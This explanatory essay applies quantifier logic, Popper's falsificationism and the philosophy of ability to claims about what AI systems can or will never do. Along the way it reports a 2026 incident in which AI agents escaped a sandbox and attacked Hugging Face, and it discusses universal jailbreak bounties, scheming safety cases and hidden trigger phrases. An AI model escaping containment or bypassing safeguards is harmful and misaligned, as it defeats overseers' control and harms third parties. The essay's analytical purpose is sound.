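# Existential and universal claims about what AI systems do

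## What do "it can", "it never will" and "it wants" each claim?

Claims about what AI systems do differ in how many cases they cover. "This model can write a working exploit" is an existential claim, which is true if at least one case fits it. "This model will never help anyone make a nerve agent" is a universal claim, which must hold in every conversation the model might have. Evidence about AI systems mostly comes one case at a time, as a tester enters a prompt and records what the model does. A single record can establish an existential claim, but a universal claim usually needs more than that.

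### Some and all

Suppose someone has a locked door and a ring of twelve keys. "Some key on this ring opens the door" is an existential claim, and one key that works is enough to prove it. That key is a witness, a single case that makes an existential claim true. "No key on this ring opens the door" is a universal claim, because it means that all twelve fail. A key that works would be a counterexample, a single case that makes a universal claim false. The twelve keys are the domain, the set of cases that the claim covers. Because this domain is small and every key is within reach, a person can settle either claim by trying them all.

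Two symbols shorten all this. The existential quantifier ∃ stands for "there is at least one", and the universal quantifier ∀ stands for "for every". With K for the keys on the ring, O(k) for "key k opens the door" and ¬ for "not", the two claims become:

∃k ∈ K: O(k)

∀k ∈ K: ¬O(k)

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that an existential quantifier works like a very long "or", and a universal quantifier like a very long "and". This makes it easy to see what happens when somebody denies one. To deny "key 1 opens it, or key 2 opens it, or key 3…" is to hold that key 1 fails and key 2 fails and so on to the end of the ring. To deny that every key fails, one success is enough. So the denial of a "some" claim is always an "all" claim, and the denial of an "all" claim is always a "some" claim:

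¬∃k O(k) is the same as ∀k ¬O(k)

¬∀k O(k) is the same as ∃k ¬O(k)

Kang and Kim apply the two kinds of claim to an event of July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was a counterexample to the universal claim "Nothing ever gets out of this sandbox" and a witness for the existential claim "There is a way out of this sandbox." OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on the fact that one observation can refute a universal claim that no number of observations can establish.

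In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by a model, many of them with proofs in a form that a computer can check. A mathematician wants to establish that a proof of a theorem exists, and a single checked proof is a witness to that claim. This is easier than what the person responsible for a sandbox wants to establish, which is a universal claim that no single example can prove.

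### Prompts, runs and deployment

These claims are less clear-cut for AI systems than for keys. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt as an input, such as text or an image, that a system processes to generate an output, and deployment as the process of putting a system into operational use. A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that even at temperature 0, where the software should always take the most probable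 token, the models that companies offer over the internet still vary in their outputs.

The same prompt can lead to different outcomes, so "run" will mean one execution of a model. The prompt is also only part of what the model responds to. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as systems that operate over many turns, call tools, change their surroundings and adapt to intermediate results. By the fortieth step, an agent's input includes the results of the previous thirty-nine. "Situation" will therefore mean everything the system receives on a given occasion: the prompt, the tools, the earlier messages and the surroundings.

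### Four claims

Write D for a domain of situations, s for a situation in it, r for a possible run in that situation, and X(s, r) for "run r in situation s gives X". Then:

- **"It can do X"** means that some situation and some run give X. ∃s ∈ D ∃r: X(s, r)
- **"It cannot do X"** means that none does. ∀s ∈ D ∀r: ¬X(s, r)
- **"It will never do X"** means that no run in any situation in the domain gives X. ∀s ∈ D ∀r: ¬X(s, r)
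- **"It wants Y"** means, provisionally, that across the situations where Y is at stake the system would act for Y. ∀s ∈ D(Y): the system would act for Y in s

"Cannot" and "will never" have the same form, but in ordinary use they cover different situations. "Cannot" normally covers every situation anyone could set up, including those with expert prompting and the best tools, while "will never" covers only the situations that will actually arise. For example, a model may be able to write ransomware and still refuse every customer who asks.

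"Cannot" makes a universal claim, though it sounds like a report of a failed attempt. A failed attempt shows only that the system did not do X on that run. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a claim of this type. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and Google DeepMind's rested on its model's inability to scheme. The argument required the model to lack both basic situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and stealth at the level of the best humans. The reviewers objected that the company relied almost exclusively on behavioural tests and never argued that tests alone were adequate for such a strong claim. Their complaint seems fair, because each failed test removes only one possible counterexample, and someone still has to argue that there are no others.

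The definition of "it wants Y" is a stand-in, and what wanting amounts to is a harder question. The word "would" in the definition matters because it extends the claim to situations that nobody has tried. Suppose "wants" covered only the situations that actually arise, and a system never meets one where its own shutdown is at stake. Logicians count a universal claim over an empty domain as true, since nothing in the domain contradicts it, so this system would count both as wanting to avoid shutdown and as wanting to be shut down. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines misalignment as a propensity, meaning how a system tends to use its capabilities.

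### The domain does half the work

Suppose a company announces that its model never gives instructions for making chlorine gas. This could be any of three different claims, depending on the domain.

The domain might be a test set of 500 prompts. The company can run all 500 and read the answers. (Even then it has checked one run per prompt, out of the many that sampling allows.)

"It never will" might be a claim about next year's traffic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models receive each day. Nobody can list next year's queries, and many will come from people who have read about methods that recently got a model to produce the behavior.

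A universal claim might also cover all possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts that are exactly ten tokens long, and current models accept vastly longer prompts. The number of possible prompts is finite, since every model has a maximum input length, but it is far too large to check them all. Kang and Kim make the same point about computer memory. A machine with n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking them all is possible in principle but not in practice. A finite list of checked cases can establish a universal claim only if the list is known to be complete.

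If the claim holds for all possible inputs, it also holds for the test set and for next year's traffic. If one of the 500 test prompts produces the instructions, the claim about all possible inputs is false. But a clean pass on all 500 doesn't guarantee that the claim will hold for next year's traffic, which may not include any of those prompts.

One response is to state the domain in the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) holds that safety claims about AI have to be conditional rather than absolute, and gives the example of a system that is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This is much more honest than just calling the system "safe". The approach works best where somebody controls the system's inputs. A public chatbot operates in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an open-ended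 domain, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use.

### One key for every door

When a claim needs two quantifiers, their order matters. In most office buildings, for every door there is some key that opens it. The claim that some single key opens every door is much stronger, because it requires a master key, which a building can easily lack.

The same distinction comes up with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. Write W(p, q) for "prompt p gets the model to answer forbidden question q":

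∀q ∃p: W(p, q), or "for every forbidden question some prompt works"

∃p ∀q: W(p, q), or "one prompt works for every forbidden question"

If one prompt works for every forbidden question, then each question has a prompt that works. The reverse does not hold. Suppose there are three forbidden questions and three prompts, and each prompt works on a different question and fails on the other two. Then every question has a prompt that works, but no single prompt works for all three.

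OpenAI pays more for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that works on every question, than for a narrower success. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, from April 2026, kept the $25,000 reward for a single prompt, now against five questions, and left rewards for anything less to the company's discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The higher reward makes sense because an attacker who has a universal jailbreak can pass it on to people with no skill of their own.

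Suppose nobody ever collects the top prize because no universal jailbreak exists. It follows that every prompt fails on at least one question. Every question on the list could still have some prompt that unlocks it, as in the example with three prompts. A defender would like the much stronger claim that no prompt unlocks any question, ∀p ∀q: ¬W(p, q), but one prompt that unlocks one question refutes it. "Universal" in these contests also covers only a list of ten or five questions, so a prompt that unlocks them all is a witness only for that list.

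### When the outputs are random

Sampling complicates "never". If a model draws its outputs at random, then "no run gives X" means that X has probability zero in every situation in the domain:

∀s ∈ D: P(X in s) = 0

Ordinary language models do not meet this standard for practically any text. The last stage of their computation, a function called softmax, turns the network's raw scores into probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-2 gives some probability even to token sequences that cannot occur in its training data, however large the data set. For example, the software that splits text into tokens for GPT-2 always turns the word "the" into one token, but the model still gives some probability to "t" followed by "he". To reduce the probability of such sequences to zero,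 Vieira and colleagues had to impose a constraint, either while the model generates text or in its architecture. They could do this because a short program can check whether a sequence of tokens is legitimate, but no such check exists for whether a paragraph helps someone make a nerve agent.

Many deployed systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which sets some probabilities to zero, but they select those tokens by rank, regardless of meaning. Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses to the same queries from 2024 Anthropic models. Many queries produced the unwanted behaviour with a probability above zero but below one in a hundred, including some that the model usually refused.

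Softmax also makes "it can" suspiciously easy to satisfy. If every string of tokens has some probability, then any language model could, by chance, print a correct proof of any theorem that has a short enough proof. Whether such a fluke counts as an ability is a separate dispute.

In practice, people say "with probability below p" instead of "with probability zero", for some small p they consider acceptable. Even the optimistic hypothesis in a test usually allows a small nonzero probability. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), "elevated risk" is one harmful answer per thousand prompts and "acceptable risk" is one per two thousand.

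How reassuring a small p is depends on how often people use the system. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ of producing X, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one X is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing X, the chance of seeing X at least once is about 0.1% over a thousand queries and about 63% over a million. A billion queries should produce X about a thousand times. A rarer X might not occur all year, and "it never happened" would then be true by luck, but someone who promised "never" in advance claimed more than that.

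"Below p" also leaves a quantifier unstated. It can mean that the probability of X is below p in every situation in the domain, or that it is below p on average over the traffic. Suppose one query in ten million uses a prompt that always produces X, and no other query ever does. The average probability is only one in ten million, but anyone who knows the prompt can get X every time. Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish the largest probability that any single query reaches from the chance that a batch of queries produces X at least once.

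The table sets out the forms side by side, with "below p" in its average sense.

| Claim | Form | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do X | ∃s ∃r: X(s, r) | One run that gives X | A complete check of all runs in all situations, or a general proof that none gives X |
| It cannot do X | ∀s ∀r: ¬X(s, r), over every situation anyone could set up | A complete check, or a general proof | One run that gives X, in any situation |
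| It will never do X | ∀s ∀r: ¬X(s, r), over the situations in deployment | A complete check of that domain, or a general proof | One run that gives X in a deployment situation |
| It does X with probability below p | P(X) < p, over a stated mix of situations | A calculation from the model itself; a sample of runs only makes the claim more credible | A calculation; a sample only makes the claim less credible, and one case is seldom enough |
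| It wants Y (provisional) | ∀s ∈ D(Y): it would act for Y | Knowledge of what it would do in every situation where Y is at stake, tried or untried | One such situation in which it would not act for Y, if the claim allows no exceptions |

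## Why can one observation refute "never" but not prove it?

The philosopher Karl Popper answered this question in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. He was writing about physics, but his argument depends only on the form of the claims, so it applies equally to "this model will never do X".

The book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, uses the example of swans. No number of white swan sightings proves that all swans are white, because the next swan may be black. Popper calls a statement about one particular case a singular statement. Singular statements can contradict a universal statement but never prove one.

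### One step of logic

Write N for "the model never gives X", and suppose a tester runs the model in situation s₁. If N is true, this run will not give X. So if the run does give X, N is false. Logicians call this step modus tollens:

N → ¬X(s₁), and X(s₁); therefore ¬N

If the run is clean, no valid step leads back to N. A clean run is what N predicts, but a rival claim, "the model gives X in exactly one situation, which nobody has tried yet", predicts it too. After ten thousand clean runs the rival still fits the record as well as N does. (The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software: testing can show that bugs are present, never that they are absent.)

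Someone could try to prove "never" by adding a premise, such as "untried situations resemble the tried ones". Philosophers call the general version of this premise the principle of induction. Popper objects that the principle is itself a universal statement about the world. If it rests on experience, it needs a second principle of induction to support it, and the second needs a third. He thinks calling the conclusion merely probable doesn't help, because whatever principle justifies the probability also needs support.

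This objection is strong against a principle meant to cover all of nature. It is weaker against a narrow premise like "next month's users will ask the same sorts of questions as last month's", which a company can at least check against its records as the months go by. But the company still has to argue for that premise separately, because the clean runs do not establish it.

### All stones, and all stones so far

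Some universal claims are easy to prove because they cover a finite list of cases that somebody could check one by one. Popper called such claims numerically universal. The claim about the twelve keys is one, and so is "in these 500 logged runs the model never gave X". Popper's example was "all thrown stones whose paths anyone has measured so far follow parabolas", which he compared with the strictly universal claim "all thrown stones follow parabolas". Nielsen (2015), in *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality*, takes this pair from a book that Popper wrote before *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* but published only in 1979.

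Popper calls a universal claim numerical rather than strict if stating it requires a proper name, or a date or place that depends on one. The claim "our chatbot will not give X in 2027" is therefore only numerically universal, since it refers to one company's product and one calendar year. It covers a finite number of cases, so someone with a complete log could settle it on 1 January 2028, but the company has to decide about the release before then.

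Some words pass or fail the test depending on what the speaker means. Nielsen repeats Popper's example of "pasteurized", which needs a proper name if it means "treated according to Louis Pasteur's instructions", but not if it means "heated to 80 degrees Celsius and kept there for ten minutes". "This model" is also ambiguous. It can mean the service that one company runs, or any computer, anywhere, that runs a particular set of weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model turns input into output). The second meaning needs no proper name, because the weights are a list of numbers. So when a company publishes a model's weights and people say that the model never gives X, they may well be making a strictly universal claim. Nobody will ever hold the complete log for that claim, because anyone can start another copy.

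### What a universal claim rules out

Popper thought of natural laws as prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", and a single such machine would refute it. He wrote of laws that "the more they prohibit the more they say". "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" prohibits nothing, so no weather can refute it.

The same standard is useful for promises about AI systems. A company that promises "The assistant never gives one customer's address to another" breaks its promise if the assistant does so even once. "The assistant aims to handle personal data responsibly" is compatible with any single run, including one in which the assistant hands over an address, so nobody could ever show that the company had broken that promise.

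Popper used the term "basic statements" for statements that can contradict a law. They have the form "there is a so-and-so at this place and time". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a basic statement must be singular and existential, and different people must be able to test it. A log entry can meet both requirements: "In session 4471, at 14:03 on 3 March, the assistant gave a customer's address to another customer." Leaving out the session and time gives "there is a run in which the assistant gives out an address". So, as with the sandbox breach, one record refutes "never" and proves "it can happen".

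Popper noted that existential and universal statements are logically symmetrical, since denying one kind gives a statement of the other kind. The asymmetry arises because observers report basic statements, which describe particular events. A basic statement can prove an existential claim or refute a universal one, but it cannot refute an existential claim or prove a universal one.

A clean record, such as "No address leaked in session 4472", reports that something did not happen. Popper's swan example shows how little such reports can support a universal claim. "If there is a swan here, it is white" is true of every place without swans, and so is "if there is a swan here, it is black". Most of the universe contains no swans, so if places without swans counted as confirmation, both "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" would have an overwhelming number of confirmations. Similarly,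 a million clean sessions in which the assistant had no access to any address do not support the claim that it keeps addresses private.

### Verses that summon the Devil

Existential claims, by contrast, can be proved by observation but not refuted by it. Seeing one white raven proves that white ravens exist, but nobody can search all of space and time to show that there are none. Popper therefore classed isolated existential claims as metaphysical, meaning outside empirical science.

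Critics found this perverse, since "there are white ravens" looks like an ordinary factual claim. Popper answered them in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). His example was the claim that some finite sequence of Latin elegiac couplets (pairs of lines in a classical metre) makes the Devil appear at once if somebody pronounces it in the appropriate manner at a certain time and place. He defined the Devil as "a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof".

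Popper believed that this claim was false, but he preferred to call it metaphysical, which left him free to reject it on grounds other than observation. Some of his positivist friends, who counted a claim as empirical if observation could verify it, told him that it was empirical and false. He asked how they knew it was false, since a reciter who failed might have used the wrong verses, the wrong pronunciation or the wrong hour. He added that if they took a probabilistic view of evidence, they ought to accept the claim, because almost any existential claim comes true somewhere in an infinite or sufficiently large universe.

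"Some prompt makes the model do X" has the same form. A tester who fails with a thousand prompts may have missed the one that works, or tried it with the wrong tools. Popper's point about a large universe also has a counterpart, since softmax makes "some run gives X" true for almost any short text X. A claim worth disputing has to be stronger, for example that some prompt gives X in at least half of its runs.

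But prompts are much easier to search than verses. A tester can restore the same model with the same settings as often as needed, so the hour does not matter. Someone who has the weights can also calculate which changes to a prompt would make X more probable, whereas a person reciting Latin gets no sign that the last attempt was nearly right. The number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion prompts of exactly two tokens, and running each one once would take about a month at a thousand prompts a second. For three-token prompts, this would take about 4,000 years, so a complete search is practical only for claims about very small domains.

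Extra information about where to look can shrink the domain. Popper described the search for the chemical element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium. All attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. The claim "There is an element 72" was not testable on its own, but it was testable together with Bohr's theory. Similarly, "this model has a secret trigger phrase" is very hard to refute, but it becomes easy to refute if the claim also says that the phrase is a date in the 2020s written in the usual American way and that it works every time, because there are only 3,653 dates to try.

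### For every safeguard, some jailbreak

People who work on security sometimes say that for every safeguard there is a jailbreak. With g for a safeguard and B(p, g) for "prompt p breaks safeguard g", the claim is:

∀g ∃p: B(p, g)

A thousand broken safeguards do not prove that every safeguard has a jailbreak, since the next one might hold. An unbroken safeguard does not refute the claim either, because its jailbreak may exist without anyone having found it. Refuting the claim would require showing that no prompt breaks that safeguard, which is itself a universal claim. So no finite set of observations can prove or refute the original claim. Popper took the same view of "every event has a cause", which also says that for every one thing there is some other. An event with no known cause may have an unknown one, so he left the principle outside science without calling it false.

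Swapping the quantifiers gives "Some prompt breaks every safeguard", ∃p ∀g: B(p, g), which is just as hard to settle if people can keep building new safeguards. A failure rules out only the prompt that failed, and no finite number of successes shows that a prompt will always work. A claimant can make such claims testable by making one of the domains finite, as OpenAI did when it restricted its jailbreak contest to five questions, or by setting a limit. For example, "For every safeguard, this team will find a jailbreak within forty hours" is false if one safeguard survives forty hours of the team's work.

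Claims about probability gave Popper particular trouble, because no finite record strictly contradicts them. Suppose a model gives X once in a thousand runs on average. Ten thousand independent runs could all lack X without contradicting that claim, though the chance of this is only about one in 22,000. If probability means long-run frequency, the claim combines universal and existential quantifiers: for every margin of error, there is some number of runs after which the frequency stays within that margin forever. No finite set of runs can refute this, since the frequency may settle down later. Popper therefore added a rule of method, that scientists decide to treat sufficiently improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out. The rule is sensible, but it is a decision about how to proceed, and a different threshold would give different refutations.

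### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists drew a very similar distinction when they tried to prove that programs work correctly. Leslie Lamport separated safety properties from liveness properties in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Roughly, a safety property means that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. "Safety" here is a technical term, much narrower than in "AI safety".

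Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave exact definitions in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. Here σ stands for an infinite sequence, α for a finite beginning and β for an infinite continuation.

- P is a safety property if every σ that violates P has a finite beginning α that no continuation can repair: for every β, αβ violates P.
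- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can still turn out well: for every α there is some β such that αβ satisfies P.

"The agent never emails anyone outside the company" is a safety property. Once the agent sends such an email, nothing it does later can undo the violation, and the log up to that moment refutes the claim. "The agent eventually stops after a stop command" is a liveness property. An agent that has ignored the command for three days has not yet violated it, because it might stop on the fourth day. A testable promise therefore needs a deadline. "The agent stops within ten seconds" is a safety property, and an eleven-second log can refute it.

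Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property, in their sense, is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "The agent finishes the job without deleting any files" is an example, and a finite log can refute only the part about deleting files.

Liveness covers more than simple existential claims. One log that shows the agent stopping proves "the agent eventually stops." But "the agent eventually answers every request" combines a universal claim about requests with an existential claim about answers, and if requests keep arriving, no finite log can prove it.

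The table sorts five claims by whether a finite set of trustworthy records could prove or refute them. The domain is assumed to be too large to search completely, except in the row about logged runs.

| Claim | Can records prove it? | Can records refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt gets the model to write a working exploit | Yes, with one run | No |
| The agent never emails anyone outside the company | No | Yes, with one email |
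| The model gave no harmful answer in these 500 logged runs | Yes, by reading all 500 | Yes, with one harmful answer |
| For every safeguard there is a jailbreak | No | No |
| The model gives X with probability below one in a thousand | No | No, unless testers add a rule for rejecting improbable results |

### When the record itself is in doubt

The table speaks of trustworthy records, and real records can be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* presents this difficulty as the Duhem–Quine thesis, which takes its name from the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. According to the thesis, scientists often cannot test a theory in isolation, because they need other assumptions to get a prediction out of it. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that something in the whole set is false:

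(N and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) → E, and ¬E; therefore at least one of N, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false

Suppose a company claims that its coding agent never writes to the live database, but the log shows a write from the agent's account at 02:10. This refutes the claim only if nobody else uses that account, the tool that runs commands ran the one the agent gave, and the logging software recorded the right account. Someone defending the claim can argue that any of these conditions wasn't met.

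Popper accepted that such a defence is sometimes right. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it must be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. This rescue was legitimate because the new assumption led to a new prediction that could have failed. Popper objected to ad hoc rescues, which save a claim without exposing it to any further test, as when an engineer says only that the write at 02:10 must have been a glitch. If the engineer instead blames a backup script, they can test that explanation by switching the agent off for a night and seeing whether the write happens again.

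A defender can also change a definition. For example, if the agent wrote only to a temporary table, the company might decide that temporary tables are not part of the live database. Popper allowed such changes provided that people treat the result as a new claim and test it again. The new claim also rules out less than the old one, and the company should tell its customers that.

Popper's general reply was that the asymmetry is logical. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* he conceded that people can always find a way to evade a refutation, and can even reject every refuting observation without contradicting themselves. But if a basic statement is true, the universal claim it contradicts is false, while no number of true basic statements can make a strictly universal claim true. Whether to accept a given basic statement is a practical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy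 recounts his comparison with a jury, which follows rules to reach a verdict about what happened. The verdict can be mistaken, and a later court can overturn it.

This reply seems right, and there is another reason to think the asymmetry survives Duhem and Quine's objection. The same log entry refutes "it never writes to the live database" and supports "it can write to the live database". If the log is faulty, both inferences fail. Doubts about records therefore make both conclusions less certain, but they don't make "never" easier to prove.

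### Does the bad run have to happen again?

The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing books about Popper for the New York Review of Books, raised a different objection, which is that a refuting result must itself be expected to recur. A strange reading that appears once and never again would not persuade physicists to give up a law. But expecting a result to recur means reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, which Popper claimed science could do without. *Colin McGinn on Popper* (2013), a post on a website devoted to Popper's school, describes the review as a mixture of praise and misunderstanding.

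Popper's rules partly support the objection. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he wrote that a few stray observations would hardly lead scientists to reject a theory, and that they should treat it as falsified only when they discover a reproducible effect. The claim that an effect is reproducible covers more than the occasions on which someone has produced it. Popper would answer that this claim is another conjecture, which can be tested like any other and need not be inferred from the observations.

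When the biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often somebody has to reproduce an effect, Popper replied that in some cases nobody has to reproduce it even once. Suppose there was a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. If the birds have died by the time a sceptic arrives, the sceptic can still question witnesses and examine documents.

"The model never gives X" is like the claim about ravens. If the records are convincing evidence that one run gave X, the claim is false, and it remains false even if the next ten thousand runs of the same prompt don't give X. With random sampling, an output will quite often appear once and then not reappear in later runs. Repetition matters when the record is doubtful, because a second occurrence makes a logging fault less plausible. It also matters for other claims, such as "this prompt reliably breaks the model" or "the model gives X more than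 once in a thousand runs". McGinn's objection is therefore serious for laws about repeatable experiments, but it does little to weaken a well-documented counterexample to "never".

### What surviving a test adds

Popper said that a theory is corroborated, or has "proved its mettle", if it withstands detailed and severe tests and no better theory has replaced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only risky predictions count toward corroboration, meaning those that might well have turned out false. By this standard, a week of failed attacks by skilled people who know the system corroborates the claim that the system never leaks an address far more than a million sessions in which there was no address to leak.

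Corroboration gives people a reason to prefer a claim that has survived severe tests to a rival that has failed them. For Popper, it does not show that the claim is true or even probable, and the next test may refute it. The encyclopedia article *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)* describes some unease about this, because support from failed refutations looks rather like the induction he had rejected, and links it to his sceptical remark about science: "We do not know: we can only guess."

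A guess may be enough for a physicist, who can go on testing, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs a reason to rely on the claim in the future. Philosophers call this the pragmatic problem of induction, and Popper's advice was to act on the best-tested theory. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) argues that this advice is inconsistent with his answer to the original problem of induction. The charge is hard to dismiss, because if passing tests gives us no evidence about untried cases, it is unclear why a company should prefer a well-tested model to an untested one. Nearly everyone would prefer the tested model, presumably because they expect future situations to resemble the ones in the tests. Statisticians can quantify that expectation, but they need an assumption about how the tested situations relate to the untested ones, and corroboration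 does not provide it.

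## Does one success show that a model can do something?

One success shows that a model can do something if "can" means only that at least one run gives that result. But people who say that a model can translate Basque or break into a network usually expect it to do so again when they ask. Philosophers have argued for decades about the difference between these two claims, mostly with examples about darts, and much of what they worked out applies to language models.

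### If it did it, it could

Philosophers call the principle at issue Success: if someone does a thing, they are able to do it. Modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, uses the symbol ◇ for "possibly". With ◇A for "the agent is able to do A", the principle is:

A → ◇A

It is hard to deny at first that one success shows a model can do something. Boylan quotes the philosopher J. L. Austin in *Does Success Entail Ability?*. Austin thought that if a golfer sinks a putt, it simply follows in ordinary English that he has the ability to do it.

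In 1975, Anthony Kenny rejected the principle that anyone who does something is able to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, his first objection was about a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. The player cannot repeat the shot because he does not have the ability to hit the bullseye. Kenny also gave the example of his own spelling of "seize". He was never sure how to spell it, so he guessed, and was right half the time. On those occasions, he thought, he spelled the word correctly without being able to spell it. Similarly, a model that picks at random among four answers would get about a quarter of the questions in a multiple-choice test right without being able to answer them.

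Logicians can cope with the darts player fairly easily. A → ◇A is an axiom of the modal logic called T, but a weaker logic, K, does without it, so anyone who accepts the example can use K for ability. Kenny's second objection is more serious. Given a pack of cards, he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, since every card is. He could not pick out a red card on request, and he could not pick out a black one on request either. So this principle fails for ability:

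◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)

This principle is a theorem even in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, because ◇ works as an existential quantifier. Modal logicians explain "possibly A" as "A is true in at least one possible world", where a possible world is a complete way that things might go. If Kenny draws a red or black card in some world, that card is either red or black, so there is a world where he draws red or a world where he draws black. Likewise, if some run of a model outputs "yes" or "no", then some run outputs "yes" or some run outputs "no". Kenny concluded that "ability is not any kind of possibility".

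### An "all" inside the "some"

Mark Brown proposed a way round this in 1988. He kept the possible worlds but let ability range over sets of them. Roughly, an agent can do A if some option open to the agent leads to A however it turns out:

∃a ∀w ∈ a: A(w)

Here a is an option and w is a possible outcome of it. If Kenny draws a card, it is red or black in every outcome, so he can draw a red or black card on request. None of his options gives a red card in every outcome, so he cannot draw a red card on request.

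This formula is probably the debate's most useful result for claims about AI. It puts a universal quantifier inside "can", so there must be one option whose outcomes are all good, just as one key might open every door. A single success shows only that one outcome of the option was good.

"The model can do X" may mean that it can do X at least once, which a single success shows. It may also mean that it can do X on request, in the sense that some way of asking works every time or nearly every time.

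### Before the throw and after it

Boylan thinks the principle that success entails ability goes wrong only because people ignore time. Suppose a terrible darts player hits a bullseye by luck. "I hit the bullseye on that throw, so I was able to hit it on that throw" sounds undeniable, and "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd. Both reactions suggest that the principle is true.

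But a fairly bad darts player might never miss the board, yet regularly hit the bottom half when he aims for the top and the top half when he aims for the bottom. He knows before he throws that he will hit one half or the other. If success entailed ability, it would already be true either that he can hit the top half on this throw or that he can hit the bottom half on this throw, and neither seems true. Boylan then divides the board into a million numbered regions. The player is sure to hit one of them, so by the same reasoning there would be one tiny region that he is able to hit, which is hard to believe.

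His solution is that before the throw, "I can hit the top half" may be neither true nor false. It is true if some action open to the player guarantees that he will hit the top half, and false if every action guarantees that he won't. An expert whose shot never fails can truly say "I can hit the bullseye on this throw", while the same claim is false for someone who cannot reach the board. For players in between, the claim is indeterminate until the dart lands. If it hits, it becomes true that the player was able to hit the target. So past success entails past ability, although success in general does not entail ability. When a model's outputs are sampled randomly, the claim that it can do a task on a given attempt is likewise indeterminate beforehand for many tasks.

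Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the principle itself, provided that the agent was trying. His evidence is how people judge probabilities. Susie, aged five, throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. People would naturally put the chance that she will be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm at 0.1%. If ability required control, they would have to put it at zero, because they know that Susie has no control over where her darts go. These judgments also fit the law that if one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. In Mandelkern's examples, the chance that someone is able to do something is never lower than the chance that they try and succeed.

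Perhaps people who answer 0.1% are just estimating the chance that Susie will hit the bullseye. Mandelkern replies with a case where the two chances differ. If there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all, the chance that she hits falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit still seems to be 0.1%. He therefore proposes a default rule, which he admits has counterexamples:

P(S is able to do A) = P(S does A, given that S tries)

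For Kenny's cards, the rule gives a 50% chance that the player can draw red and a 50% chance that the player can draw black. On this view, one of those claims may well be true, but nobody would assert either because nobody knows which one is.

This disagreement matters less for AI than one might expect, because logs record past runs. If a log shows that a model gave X when it was trying to, Boylan and Mandelkern can both accept that the model was able to give X on that occasion, though they disagree about what was true before the run.

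Both also restrict the argument to specific abilities, which are abilities to do something at a particular time and place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these from general abilities using the example of a trained tennis player. Standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. Mandelkern thinks everyone will agree that the success principle is false for general abilities, since one bullseye at 3 pm does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. A company that announces its model can find security flaws is claiming a general ability, and even the principle's defender would not accept one demonstration as enough to support that claim.

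### What "trying" means for a model

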